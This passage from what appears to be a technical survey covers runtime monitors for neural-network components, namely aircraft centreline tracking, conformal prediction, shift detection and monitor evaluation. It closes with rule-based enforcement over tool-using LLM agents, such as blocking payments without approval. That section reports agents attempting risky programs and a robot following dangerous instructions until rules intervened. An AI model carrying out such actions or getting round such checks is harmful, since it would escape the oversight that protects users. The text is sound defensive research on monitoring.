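Since many wrong predictions are harmless, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, forecast the safety of the whole system instead. Their main example, like Cofer's, is a taxiing aircraft that follows the centreline with the help of a neural network. The aircraft must stay within five metres of the line, so the safety measure at time *t* is

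$$y_t=|\text{actual distance from the centreline}|-5\text{ m}.$$

Unlike a robustness score, this measure is negative when the aircraft is safe, and zero or positive when it has broken the rule.

The monitor reads the recent values of this measure, the network's recent outputs, and fixed conditions such as cloud cover and time of day. From these, a second neural network forecasts the measure for each of the next *h* time steps. It forecasts a range of possible values, and the monitor uses the unfavourable end of the range. It raises an alarm if

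$$\max_{1\le i\le h}\hat{y}_{t+i}\ge0.$$

Suppose the middle forecasts for the next three steps are −2.0, −1.4 and −0.9 metres, and the unfavourable ones are −1.2, −0.3 and 0.4. The most likely path is safe, but the monitor raises an alarm because the last unfavourable forecast is above zero. Engineers set *h*, which is how far ahead the monitor forecasts, so that the fallback has time to act. Forecasts further ahead give more warning but are usually less accurate.

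The monitor works without access to the network's internals, so it also suits components bought as sealed products. To train the forecaster, Sharifi and colleagues ran 1,996 scenarios in a flight simulator, averaging about 200 seconds each. In many of them, the network wrongly placed the centreline more than five metres from its real position, and the aircraft steadily followed this imaginary line. A check for sudden jumps in the network's output would find little wrong with such a run, but the safety measure shows the growing distance from the real centreline.

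This works only because a source other than the network provides the aircraft's actual position. The same method could monitor a car's distance to a vehicle that radar tracks reliably, but it could not forecast a collision with a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected, because the past distance measurements would not include that person. The forecaster is also a learned component, and it may fail in conditions that the simulations did not include.

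### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to forecasts and classifier confidence scores, which have none on their own. It measures how wrong the predictor was in earlier cases and uses those errors to set a safety margin. It works with any predictor and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution.

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, set out the procedure. Engineers collect *k* calibration cases that played no part in training, calculate the prediction error in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure probability δ, the margin *C* is the error at position

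$$p=\lceil(k+1)(1-\delta)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration cases and 95% coverage, this is

$$p=\lceil100\times0.95\rceil=95,$$

so the margin is the 95th smallest error. The reason is simple. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error.

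If the formula gives a position beyond the last case, the margin is infinite and the guarantee is useless. A useful guarantee therefore requires at least 19 cases for 95% coverage and 9,999 for 99.99%.

Lindemann and colleagues use the margin to predict whether a temporal-logic rule will hold. Suppose a car has to stay at least ten metres behind the vehicle ahead for the next five seconds. A predictor forecasts the movements of both vehicles, and from the forecast the monitor calculates a robustness score, here the smallest amount by which the distance exceeds ten metres. The error in each calibration case is the predicted score minus the true one, so it is large when the forecast was too optimistic. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 metres, then

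$$P(\text{true score}\ge\text{predicted score}-1.2)\ge0.95.$$

If the predicted score is 2.0 metres, there is 95% confidence that at least 0.8 metres will remain. If the predicted score is 0.9 metres, the lower limit is −0.3 metres, so the car may break the rule and the monitor raises an alarm.

A second version of the method puts a margin around each predicted position and calculates the worst score within those margins. It can show which part of a complicated rule is at risk, although its limits are looser.

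The 95% figure means that the car breaks the rule without an alarm in at most 5% of all cases. This is different from a detection rate, because a monitor that missed every violation would still satisfy the guarantee if the car broke the rule in only 1% of cases. The figure is also an average over all conditions, so if one drive in ten takes place at night, coverage could be 100% by day and only 50% at night.

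### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The ranking argument fails if the new case does not resemble the calibration cases. If half the drives are at night instead of a tenth, the coverage in the last example falls from 95% to 75%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the general problem, in which coverage falls short because hard cases are more common in operation than in calibration.

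One remedy is to weight the calibration cases differently. In this example, night drives are five times as common in operation as in the calibration set, so each night drive in the set should count five times as much as before, and each day drive a little more than half as much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate such ratios for whole drives or flights and use them to weight the errors in robustness scores. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) learns the weights from a few unlabelled samples collected in operation. Weighting cannot help with a condition that never occurs in the calibration set, because there are no cases to weight.

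Alternatively, engineers can assume a limit on the shift and widen the margin accordingly. One measure of shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between simulation and operation. If this distance is at most 0.03, a margin that covers 98% of cases in simulation covers at least 95% in operation. With 99 calibration cases, engineers would use the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. But if the distance could be 0.05, the margin would have to cover every case in simulation, which no finite number of calibration cases can guarantee.

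*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced this approach for temporal-logic monitors. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues extended it to groups of drones in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), adding rules about which drones can communicate with each other to those about time. They acknowledge that the size of the shift is often not known exactly in advance, so engineers have to estimate it and treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more or less cautious. The reliability of the guarantee therefore depends on that estimate.

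Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the margin during operation. Suppose the target is 5% misses. After each miss, the method lowers the permitted failure probability by 0.0095, which widens the margin, and after each success it raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore offsets 19 successes, so in the long run about one case in 20 is a miss. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), this holds for any sequence of data, even if new cases don't resemble old ones.

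However, good coverage in the long run does not protect a pedestrian from an individual miss. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that the next prediction after an unexpected shift can miss with a probability close to one, because the method calculates the margin before the outcome is known. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) finds that most existing methods adapt slowly, and aims to reduce the number of steps until coverage returns to its target. Similarity between successive images matters less. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) shows that such dependence reduces coverage only slightly if it fades quickly over time, and identifies distribution shift as the real problem.

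Adaptive methods also need feedback on whether each earlier prediction was right. This feedback arrives within seconds for a forecast of the distance to the vehicle ahead, but it may never arrive if a detector misses a child.

### Detecting a harmful shift without labels

Without labels, engineers can still look for signs that the error rate is rising across many cases, which is called fleet-level monitoring. But repeating a statistical test makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run on new data every day for 100 days, has a 99.4% chance of raising at least one. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the probability of a false alarm over the whole period, however often engineers look at the results.

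One kind of sequential test works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets that new data differ from a reference set. For example, it might rank the confidence of each new prediction among the reference values and bet that low ranks will come up too often. It raises an alarm if its money reaches 20 units. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) concentrates on shifts that begin after a long normal period, such as when a sensor starts to degrade, because a useful monitor has to react quickly whenever a shift begins.

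Such a test detects any change in the confidence scores, including harmless ones. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies a betting-based test to the errors themselves, so it raises an alarm only when performance becomes unacceptable. However, calculating the errors requires labels.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing labels with a second model that estimates how wrong the first one is. The estimates can be poor, as long as they are usually higher for larger errors. The method has these steps:

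1. Train the error estimator on labelled data.
2. On other labelled data, choose a threshold such that most cases above it really do have large errors.
3. In operation, track the share of cases above the threshold, and calculate a lower limit for the true share that is valid at all times.
4. Raise an alarm when this lower limit exceeds the original rate of large errors by more than a tolerance, with allowances for statistical uncertainty.

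Suppose the original rate is at most 11% and the tolerance is two percentage points, so the alarm limit is 13%. After 500 images, 17% are above the threshold, but the lower limit is only 11% because the sample is small. After 2,000 images, 16% are above the threshold and the lower limit has risen to 13.4%, so the monitor raises an alarm.

The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the estimator wrongly flags cases no more often than it did in calibration. Rain could break this assumption if it caused the estimator to flag images that the detector still handled well. If children in dark coats cause a new kind of mistake that the estimator misses, the monitor raises no alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in realistic settings. Their experiments on the estimator used tables of data such as house prices and bicycle rentals, where learning which groups a model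 handles badly may be easier than with camera images.

A few true labels make the test more dependable. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses estimates for most cases and corrects them with a small labelled sample. For example, a monitor might estimate an error rate of 6% over 10,000 images. If its estimate for 200 labelled images is 5% but their true error rate is 9%, the estimate is 4 percentage points too low, and the corrected rate for the 10,000 images is 6 + 4 = 10%. For a fleet of cars, people could label a few hundred images each week.

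Engineers can combine these methods, for example by running an autoencoder on the images and consistency checks on the detections. A combination helps to the extent that one monitor covers what another misses:

| Family | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Input monitors | Camera faults, unusual weather and unfamiliar scenes | Wrong predictions on familiar-looking images |
| Activation monitors | Images that the network processes in an unusual way | Wrong predictions with ordinary activations |
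| Confidence and ensembles | Ambiguous images, and images on which networks disagree | Confident mistakes that all the networks share |
| Second sensor | Missing, misplaced or invented objects | Wrong classes if the sensor measures only shape and distance, and failures that affect both sensors |
| Assertions over time | Flickering, jumps and sudden disappearances | Objects that the detector never reports |
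| Forecasts of a safety measure | An approaching violation, whatever its cause | Dangers that leave no trace in the measurements |
| Conformal prediction | Cases where the system may break a rule, with a known limit on missed violations | Violations after a shift larger than engineers allowed for |
| Sequential tests | A lasting rise in errors across many cases | A single wrong prediction, and, without labels, errors that the estimator does not recognise |

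## How well do these monitors perform in experiments?

In published experiments, the better monitors catch most of the failures that researchers provoke, but they often raise many false alarms. Their scores depend heavily on what the researchers count as success and which failures they include, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable.

### Detection rates, false alarms and the area under the curve

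Suppose a monitor gives three failures suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless cases scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The choice of threshold determines both the detection rate and the false alarm rate:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 0.60 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
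| 0.15 | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Here the failure scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the area is 0.83. A perfect monitor reaches 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

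The area under the curve lets researchers compare monitors without choosing a threshold, but a monitor in a car needs one. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) showed that the area can hide a lot about how a monitor performs. They proposed a shared set of test cases and seven metrics, because other researchers had mostly used their own scenarios and metrics. One test case used a simple confidence threshold as the monitor for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The monitor had to separate 10,000 familiar photographs from 10,000 taken from another collection.

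Despite an area under the curve of 0.857, the monitor detected only 28% of the unfamiliar photographs at a threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar ones. The reported precision (the share of alarms that are correct) implies that a threshold strict enough to detect 95% of the unfamiliar photographs would also have flagged about 57% of the familiar ones. To bring accuracy on the accepted photographs back to the network's normal level, the monitor would have had to reject 77% of all photographs, although only half of the full set was unfamiliar.

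The same team also trained an autoencoder on simulated images of a sunny motorway. It separated them perfectly from images with added fog and from images of city streets, with an area of 1 in both cases. The scores for city streets were much closer to those for the motorway, so they would be the first to overlap in a harder test. The experiment didn't run a detector, so it doesn't show whether fog or city streets would have caused mistakes. The proposed test cases also include real recordings of driving at night and in rain, but Henriksson and colleagues reported no results for them.

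### What the alarms do to the car

Guérin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure a monitor's effect on the whole system instead. Engineers first define a safety score *S* and a mission score *M* for what follows each prediction. They then compare the component alone, the component with its monitor, and a perfect component, averaging over *n* test cases:

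$$\text{safety gain}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(S_i^{\text{monitored}}-S_i^{\text{alone}}\bigr)$$

$$\text{residual hazard}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(S_i^{\text{perfect}}-S_i^{\text{monitored}}\bigr)$$

$$\text{availability cost}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(M_i^{\text{alone}}-M_i^{\text{monitored}}\bigr)$$

The safety gain plus the residual hazard equals the hazard of the component without a monitor. The availability cost is how much of the system's job goes undone because of the monitor's alarms.

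The team tried this on a simulated car whose pedestrian detector triggers emergency braking. In each run, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor raises an alarm if the image has too little contrast or if a detection suddenly appears in front of the car, and any alarm stops the car. The team ran the scenario 53 times with 12 kinds of image fault, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

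| Measure | Scored on the detector's errors in each image | Scored on accidents and driving time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain (higher is better) | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Residual hazard (lower is better) | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Availability cost (lower is better) | 0.065 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good at catching the detector's errors but poor at preventing accidents. The detector was wrong in about 25% of the images, and the monitor caught three quarters of those errors while flagging about 9% of the correct images. Without the monitor, about 15% of the runs ended in a collision. The monitor prevented only half of these collisions, and it reduced the car's driving time by 80%.

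The two results differ because a run has up to 220 steps and one alarm ends the drive. Even a correct alarm can end it needlessly if the detector's error was harmless. The experiment exaggerates both effects to some extent, since the simulated car stops instantly, which no real car can do, and never sets off again. The sample is also small. If about eight runs ended in a collision and the monitor prevented four, the 95% confidence interval for the share it prevents would be 16% to 84%.

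A test on drones produced a similar contrast. The monitor re-examined possible emergency landing sites at higher resolution and rejected unsafe ones. It removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on each site separately, but only about a third when scored on where the drone landed. When the monitor rejected every site, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was, so rejecting a safe site could make the outcome worse.

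### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Many experiments score a monitor on whether it flags unfamiliar images, even if the network gets those images right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that experiments should instead test whether a monitor catches wrong predictions, because unfamiliarity is only a proxy for them.

Their example of brightened photographs makes the difference easy to calculate. A network classifies 93.7% of the original photographs correctly, and 80.4% after the team brightens them by a factor of two. Suppose a monitor is perfect at recognising brightened images and processes 10,000 of each kind:

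| Images | Monitor's decision | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Accepts all | 9,370 | 630 |
| Brightened | Rejects all | 8,040 | 1,960 |

This monitor has a perfect score for detecting unfamiliar images. It catches 1,960 of the 2,590 wrong predictions (76%), but it also rejects 46% of the correct ones.

Guérin and colleagues ran this comparison on a larger scale. They combined each of three image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar input. Three kinds were images of objects the network had no class for, three were altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated), and three were deliberate attacks. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. They simulated a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs perfectly. When the unfamiliar images showed objects without a class, every prediction on them was wrong by definition. Even then, the monitor missed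 more than 7% of all errors in at least half of the scenarios, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. The monitor missed a larger share of errors with altered images and attacks.

The choice of test also changes which monitor looks best. The team compared six published monitors, including the box monitor by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling. The box monitor was clearly the most cautious, with the highest detection rate, when the monitors were scored on wrong predictions, but not when they were scored on unfamiliar inputs. An engineer who relied on published results for unfamiliar inputs could therefore pick the wrong monitor for detecting wrong predictions.

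A network usually misclassifies some of its own training images, and a monitor that learns from all the training images accepts those mistakes as normal. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average detection rate of a simple box monitor from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

The argument has a limit when accuracy is very low. At the strongest brightening in Guérin and colleagues' example, the network is right only 38% of the time. A car should probably not act on any of those predictions, even the correct ones, but if a monitor is scored on whether it rejects only wrong predictions, each correct one it rejects counts as a false alarm. Guérin and colleagues accept that engineers can define a set of images as unfamiliar if accuracy on it falls below a chosen level, but they point out that this describes the set as a whole and doesn't identify which individual images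 are unfamiliar.

Members of the same team have kept to this view in two later publications. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), an empirical study of how to choose thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, however unfamiliar the image. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues, which the whole team co-wrote, cites a benchmark by some of its own authors in which most detectors of unfamiliar inputs had many false alarms and misses when judged against the network's actual failures. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) goes further by proposing to check whether the network's internal values contain the features it normally relies on. Those features can be missing even when the image looks valid and the network's output is confident.

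### Predicting failures in a driving simulator

The most detailed experiments on whole driving systems use networks that steer a simulated car. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) built SelfOracle, an autoencoder-based monitor meant to raise an alarm several seconds before the car crashes or leaves the road. They ran 72 simulations, testing three steering networks on three tracks in eight conditions. One condition matched the sunny weather of the training data, and the others added rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, or combinations of these. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a success only if it came more than four seconds before the failure.

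SelfOracle's threshold was set to flag about 5% of windows in sunny weather. In the changed conditions, the best version detected 77% of failures in advance and raised false alarms in 12% of harmless windows. The area under the curve was 0.92. However, only 28% of the alarms were correct, because harmless windows greatly outnumbered dangerous ones.

A monitor's precision can depend more on how often the car fails than on how good the monitor is. SelfOracle had its largest area under the curve, 0.95, on the steering network Chauffeur, but only 20% of its alarms there were correct, compared with about 33% on the other two networks. Chauffeur failed less often, so there were fewer real failures to detect.

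Another version of SelfOracle predicted each image from the preceding ones. Its area under the curve was 0.915, close to the best version's 0.924. But at the threshold set by the same procedure, it detected only 10% of the failures, a weakness that comparing the areas alone would not have revealed.

Stocco and colleagues also found that predictions made six seconds before a failure were almost as good as those made just before it. They caution against giving this result much weight, because the simulator worsened the weather gradually, so the images were already unusual long before the car left the road.

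Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared SelfOracle with newer methods on 265 failures. Some of these happened in extreme or milder weather. Others happened in sunshine, because the team used steering networks with deliberately introduced faults, such as inadequate training. The methods included ensembles of five or 50 networks and dropout (repeated runs of one network with random neurons switched off). ThirdEye, an earlier tool, examines which parts of the image the network responds to. The table gives averages for alarms one, two and three seconds before the failure:

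| Monitor | Detected, extreme weather | Detected, milder weather | Detected, faulty network | Correct alarms, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 89% | 92% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% |

SelfOracle did well in bad weather but missed many failures of the faulty networks. It checks only whether the image is unfamiliar, and a sunny road looks normal even when the network is about to steer off it.

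The ensembles were also fast. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, and one of 50 took 17.7 milliseconds, on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. The steering network is tiny by current standards, though, so an ensemble of large pedestrian detectors would need far more computation.

There are several reasons to treat these results with caution. Grewal and colleagues report each method's results at the threshold that worked best in the experiment, which engineers can't know before release. They say in one place that they counted false alarms in sunny drives, but in another that they measured precision in abnormal conditions, so the last column is hard to interpret. They also had to retrain the steering network to build the ensembles, which they then scored on recordings from earlier drives. The disagreement they measured was therefore among the retrained networks,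 and it doesn't directly show how uncertain the original network was while driving.

Results from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same monitor. Using the stricter of its two original thresholds in both experiments, SelfOracle detected 56% of failures in 2019 and 79% in 2024. The share of its alarms that were correct was 32% in 2019 and 60% in 2024. Both experiments used the same simulator and basic monitor design, but the later one had different failures and accepted alarms that came much closer to the failure.

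### Recent tests for aircraft

Salvi and colleagues scored their 2025 monitor for automated driving with the three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* uses the same measures to test monitors for an aircraft that finds the runway with a camera. In that experiment, a small detection network made errors on about 20% of the images. The experiment combined monitors that check whether the image fits the intended operating conditions, whether it is unfamiliar, and whether the prediction is likely to be wrong.

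Together, these monitors rejected about half of the errors, at an availability cost of about 0.3. If both figures are shares of all images, as in the per-image scoring of the pedestrian test, the monitors rejected about three correct predictions for every wrong one. They would then have rejected 40% of the images but lowered the error rate among accepted predictions only from about 20% to 17%.

The ranking of the monitors also depended on image quality. On ordinary images, one monitor improved safety about as much as the others while reducing availability much less, but it lost this advantage when the team artificially corrupted the images.

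NASA's centreline-tracking system is a more complete design, but there is less evidence about its accuracy. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) describe a neural network that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along the runway, and a monitor that checks more than two dozen temporal-logic and threshold rules. They first looked for the system's weaknesses in a flight simulator, where each run takes about three minutes, and then wrote rules based on what they found.

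The network was trained on images recorded at nine in the morning. It did well around noon, but one weakness was that the system practically stopped working in the afternoon, when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. The monitor therefore allows it to operate only between 9:00 and 14:30.

Dirt on the camera lens could also make the system fail if it was near the horizon or close to the front wheel, while the same patch elsewhere did little harm. He and colleagues had already proposed in 2022 that the monitor should react only to dirt in these sensitive areas, because reacting to all dirt would raise many false alarms. The 2024 version can also switch between two networks. One steers better overall, but the other copes better with dirt, so the monitor switches to it when a patch appears in a sensitive area.

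This is a sensible way to find out what a monitor should check, and it covers the whole aircraft instead of single predictions. But neither paper reports a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so we don't know how often the monitor would have prevented an excursion or stopped the aircraft unnecessarily.

### Why a fair test is hard to build

Researchers need failures to measure a monitor's detection rate, but a good component rarely fails by itself, so they usually add something they expect to make it fail. Ferreira and colleagues describe the common methods: mixing in images from another dataset, adding noise or blur, changing the weather in a simulator, and attacking the network. Each method starts with a list of known threats, so the score measures how well the monitor handles failures that somebody has already thought of.

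The choice of threats can determine how well a monitor scores. In the experiment by Grewal and colleagues, SelfOracle would have had a detection rate of 95% if the test had used only extreme weather, and 57% if it had used only faulty networks. Neither figure can be used to predict how SelfOracle would handle a kind of failure missing from both tests, such as a pedestrian detector missing a child in a dark coat because it never learned to recognise one.

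The people who design a monitor often also design its test, with the same threats in mind. In the pedestrian experiment, the monitor checked for low contrast to catch fog and blurred images, and the injected faults included smoke and reduced contrast. This is reasonable when such faults are likely on the road, but it makes the test easier than one with faults the designers did not foresee. Test generators can widen the range of failures, although someone still has to decide which changes they try. They also produce images that no longer match their labels, and rejections of these images count as successes for the monitor even though it would never encounter them on the road.

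*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) presents monitoring as a way around this problem, with real inputs replacing invented test cases. In its framework, engineers list the system's requirements, identify the inputs and outputs that could violate them, attach a monitor to each of these, and test the monitors. They also keep records in operation so that they can find failures the monitors missed. The paper includes an example design for a heart-disease diagnosis system but no new experiments, because it relies on other researchers' published results for each monitor.

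Monitors also need testing. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that this is easier than testing the network, since a monitor gives a yes-or-no verdict. They suggest checking whether the monitor flags artificially altered data as unfamiliar, but Guérin and colleagues showed that this kind of test is misleading. A monitor could pass it and still accept every wrong prediction on ordinary-looking images. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands how widely the published methods work.

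Researchers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Every output of a steering network is slightly wrong, so they have to choose how much error to allow. He and colleagues found that almost none of the simulated taxi runs succeeded if the aircraft had to stay within 30 feet (about 9 metres) of the centreline. About half succeeded with a limit of 40 feet, and all of them did with 50 feet. A monitor tested on these runs would have had to predict failure in almost every run under the 30-foot limit and in none under the 50-foot limit.

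An alarm changes what happens next, so to find out whether it prevented an accident, researchers have to repeat the same situation without the monitor. This is easy in a simulator but impossible on a real road, so only simulated evaluations measure prevented accidents directly. Their results depend on how closely the simulator resembles the road.

### Do thresholds carry over?

SelfOracle offers the clearest evidence that a monitor's false alarm rate may not hold when conditions change. Its false alarms were counted in windows where the car was not about to fail. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of these windows in sunshine, it flagged 4.6%, so the statistical method worked as intended, but in changed weather it flagged 11.9%. With a stricter threshold meant to flag 1%, the rate rose from 0.2% in sunshine to 5.2% in changed weather. A driver used to few alarms in sunshine would therefore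 get many more needless ones in the first heavy rain, and would have to decide whether to trust the monitor.

Stocco and colleagues regard the increase as moderate and expected, since even a harmless stretch of road looks different in rain. That is fair for a research prototype, but in a product, the rate in the worst ordinary weather matters more than the rate in the conditions used to set the threshold. Raising the threshold also reduces detection, from 77% to 56% at the stricter setting.

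Other experiments mostly don't address how to choose a threshold. Guérin and colleagues gave five of their six monitors the threshold that best balanced precision and detection rate (the sixth, the box monitor, needs none), and explicitly left the choice of threshold for other work. Their results, like those of Grewal and colleagues, therefore show what a monitor can do when somebody has found a good threshold for it.

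The centreline system's limits are easier to inspect, but they are just as tied to one setting. The ban on operating after 14:30 reflects the shadow that one simulated aircraft casts on the runway at that hour. The shadow would fall elsewhere in another season or on a runway with a different heading. Even in the original simulation, performance began to drop after 14:00, so the rule allows half an hour of operation in worsening conditions. The map of sensitive areas on the lens depends on how the network was trained, so engineers would have to redo it after retraining.

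Replacing the network can invalidate a monitor's results. Guérin and colleagues state in their paper on metrics that a score applies only to a specific monitor, network and range of conditions, and that the same method may perform differently with another network. A carmaker that updates its detector every month would need to re-evaluate the monitor every month.

### Evidence from real operation

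The experiments above used image collections and simulators. Results from systems in daily use are much scarcer, as the 2026 review of production systems by Naveed and colleagues showed. Auto GCAS has been used in flight for years, but it doesn't have to judge a neural network's predictions.

A fleet of vehicles could provide some of the missing evidence. Ferreira and colleagues explain that engineers have to record the images and sensor readings, label them afterwards, and should repeat this regularly as conditions change. False alarms are easier to measure because nearly all driving is harmless, and people can soon estimate how many alarms were needless by checking a sample.

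Detection rates take much longer to measure, because they require real failures, including those for which the monitor raised no alarm. If a monitor catches every one of 29 independent failures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 90%. For a rate of at least 99%, it would have to catch 299 in a row. A better detector fails less often, so a fleet has to drive longer to collect that many failures, and a major update to the detector may mean starting the count again.

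## Is monitoring easier for AI agents that act through software tools?

These agents are easier to monitor in one important respect, because a monitor can read exactly what the agent is about to do. A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "pay Meyer $80". Each call has a name and a list of arguments, and the software can log it. A monitor can therefore check a rule about payments much as a conventional monitor checks a speed limit. But such a rule often only approximates what people want, such as sensible spending, which remains hard to monitor.

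### A payment rule, step by step

Suppose an agent may pay someone only if the user has approved that payee and amount within the past 24 hours. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write rules of this kind in a temporal logic that has time limits and variables for data such as names. With **O** for "at some earlier moment", the rule for a payee *p* and an amount *m* is

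$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall p,m\,\bigl(\text{pay}(p,m)\rightarrow\mathbf{O}_{\le 24\,\text{h}}\,\text{approve}(p,m)\bigr).$$

Here is an invented log:

| Time | Event | Matching approval? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Agent opens an invoice from Meyer for $80 | Not needed | Allow |
| Monday 09:01 | Agent proposes to pay Meyer $80 | No | Block |
| Monday 09:05 | User approves $80 for Meyer | – | Store the approval |
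| Monday 09:06 | Agent proposes to pay Meyer $80 | Yes | Allow |
| Monday 09:07 | Agent proposes to pay Meyer $800 | No, the amount differs | Block |
| Monday 09:08 | Agent proposes to pay Meyer $80 | Yes | Allow |
| Tuesday 10:00 | Agent proposes to pay Meyer $80 | No, it has expired | Block |

The second payment on Monday is probably a mistake, but the monitor applied the rule correctly. Whoever wrote the rule forgot to say that each approval covers only one payment.

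The monitor for the payment rule can decide on each call before the tool runs, because the rule depends on what happened before the call. The braking rule depended on what happened afterward, so its monitor could report a violation only once the deadline had passed. Blocking a payment is also a milder fallback than braking, since a payment can usually wait a few minutes.

Some rules for agents require a later action, such as a confirmation after every refund. These rules are easier to check for an agent than for a system that runs indefinitely, because an agent's session has a definite end. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a method that reminds the agent of unfinished duties at the end of the session and counts any that remain as violations.

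### Enforcing rules while the agent works

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language in which users write such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. In their example, the agent must ask the user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. Enforcement works as follows:

1. The language model proposes an action, such as transferring $100 to Bob.
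2. AgentSpec intercepts the proposal and finds the rules that transfers trigger.
3. It checks each rule's conditions, in this case whether Bob is outside the family.
4. If all the conditions hold, it applies the response, which can be to stop the task, ask the user, carry out a preset action or have the language model reconsider.
5. If no rule applies, the tool runs and its result goes back to the language model.

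Wang and colleagues first tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). Another 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent had not written the flaw it was told to write. Excluding those, the rules flagged 91%. The team inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was false.

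A second test used a household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, depending on the category. With rules it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions took one to three milliseconds, compared with about 10 to 25 seconds for a whole task. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that they tested, so the tests included no unforeseen dangers.

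Rules can also help an agent succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an airline-booking agent whose tools would carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbade it. In 78% of the failures, the booking database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. The team added four checks that compared each proposed change with the database and gave the agent a reason when they blocked a change. The success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team did not repeat that test.

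Nearly all the gain for the weaker agent came from one check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another check was right only 5% of the time. The checks added little in a retail benchmark, where the tools already rejected forbidden requests.

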